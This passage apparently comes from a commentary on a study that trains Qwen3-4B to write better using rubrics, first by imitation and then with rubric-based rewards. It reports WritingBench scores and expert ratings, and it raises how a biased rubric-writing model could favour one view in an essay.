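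The policy receives the rubric before it writes. It first learns to imitate the best of five texts that Qwen3-32B wrote for each request, then trains on rewards from the same rubrics. The table shows WritingBench scores for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of two models.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation, no rubric | 0.725 |
| Imitation, rubric written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then rubric rewards | 0.766 |
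| Imitation, rubric written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, then rubric rewards | 0.863 |

The three-step rubrics were clearly better than the one-step ones, but the rewards account for only 0.047 of the total 0.182 gain. Much of the rest may come from showing the policy a good rubric before it writes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Zhao and colleagues did not train, scored 0.796 on its own and 0.864 after revising its texts using similar rubrics.

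The average score from four experts, who didn't know which model had written each text, also rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. These ratings show that a model can learn to write better from rubrics that aren't based on a reference, but not that leaving out the reference helped, because the main experiments include no version with reference-based rewards.

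Even without a reference, a rubric could also favor one answer because the model that wrote it is biased toward that answer. For an essay on promises to the dead, a model biased toward the view that such promises are binding might include a criterion that the essay explain why the duty survives. Essay C would fail that criterion.
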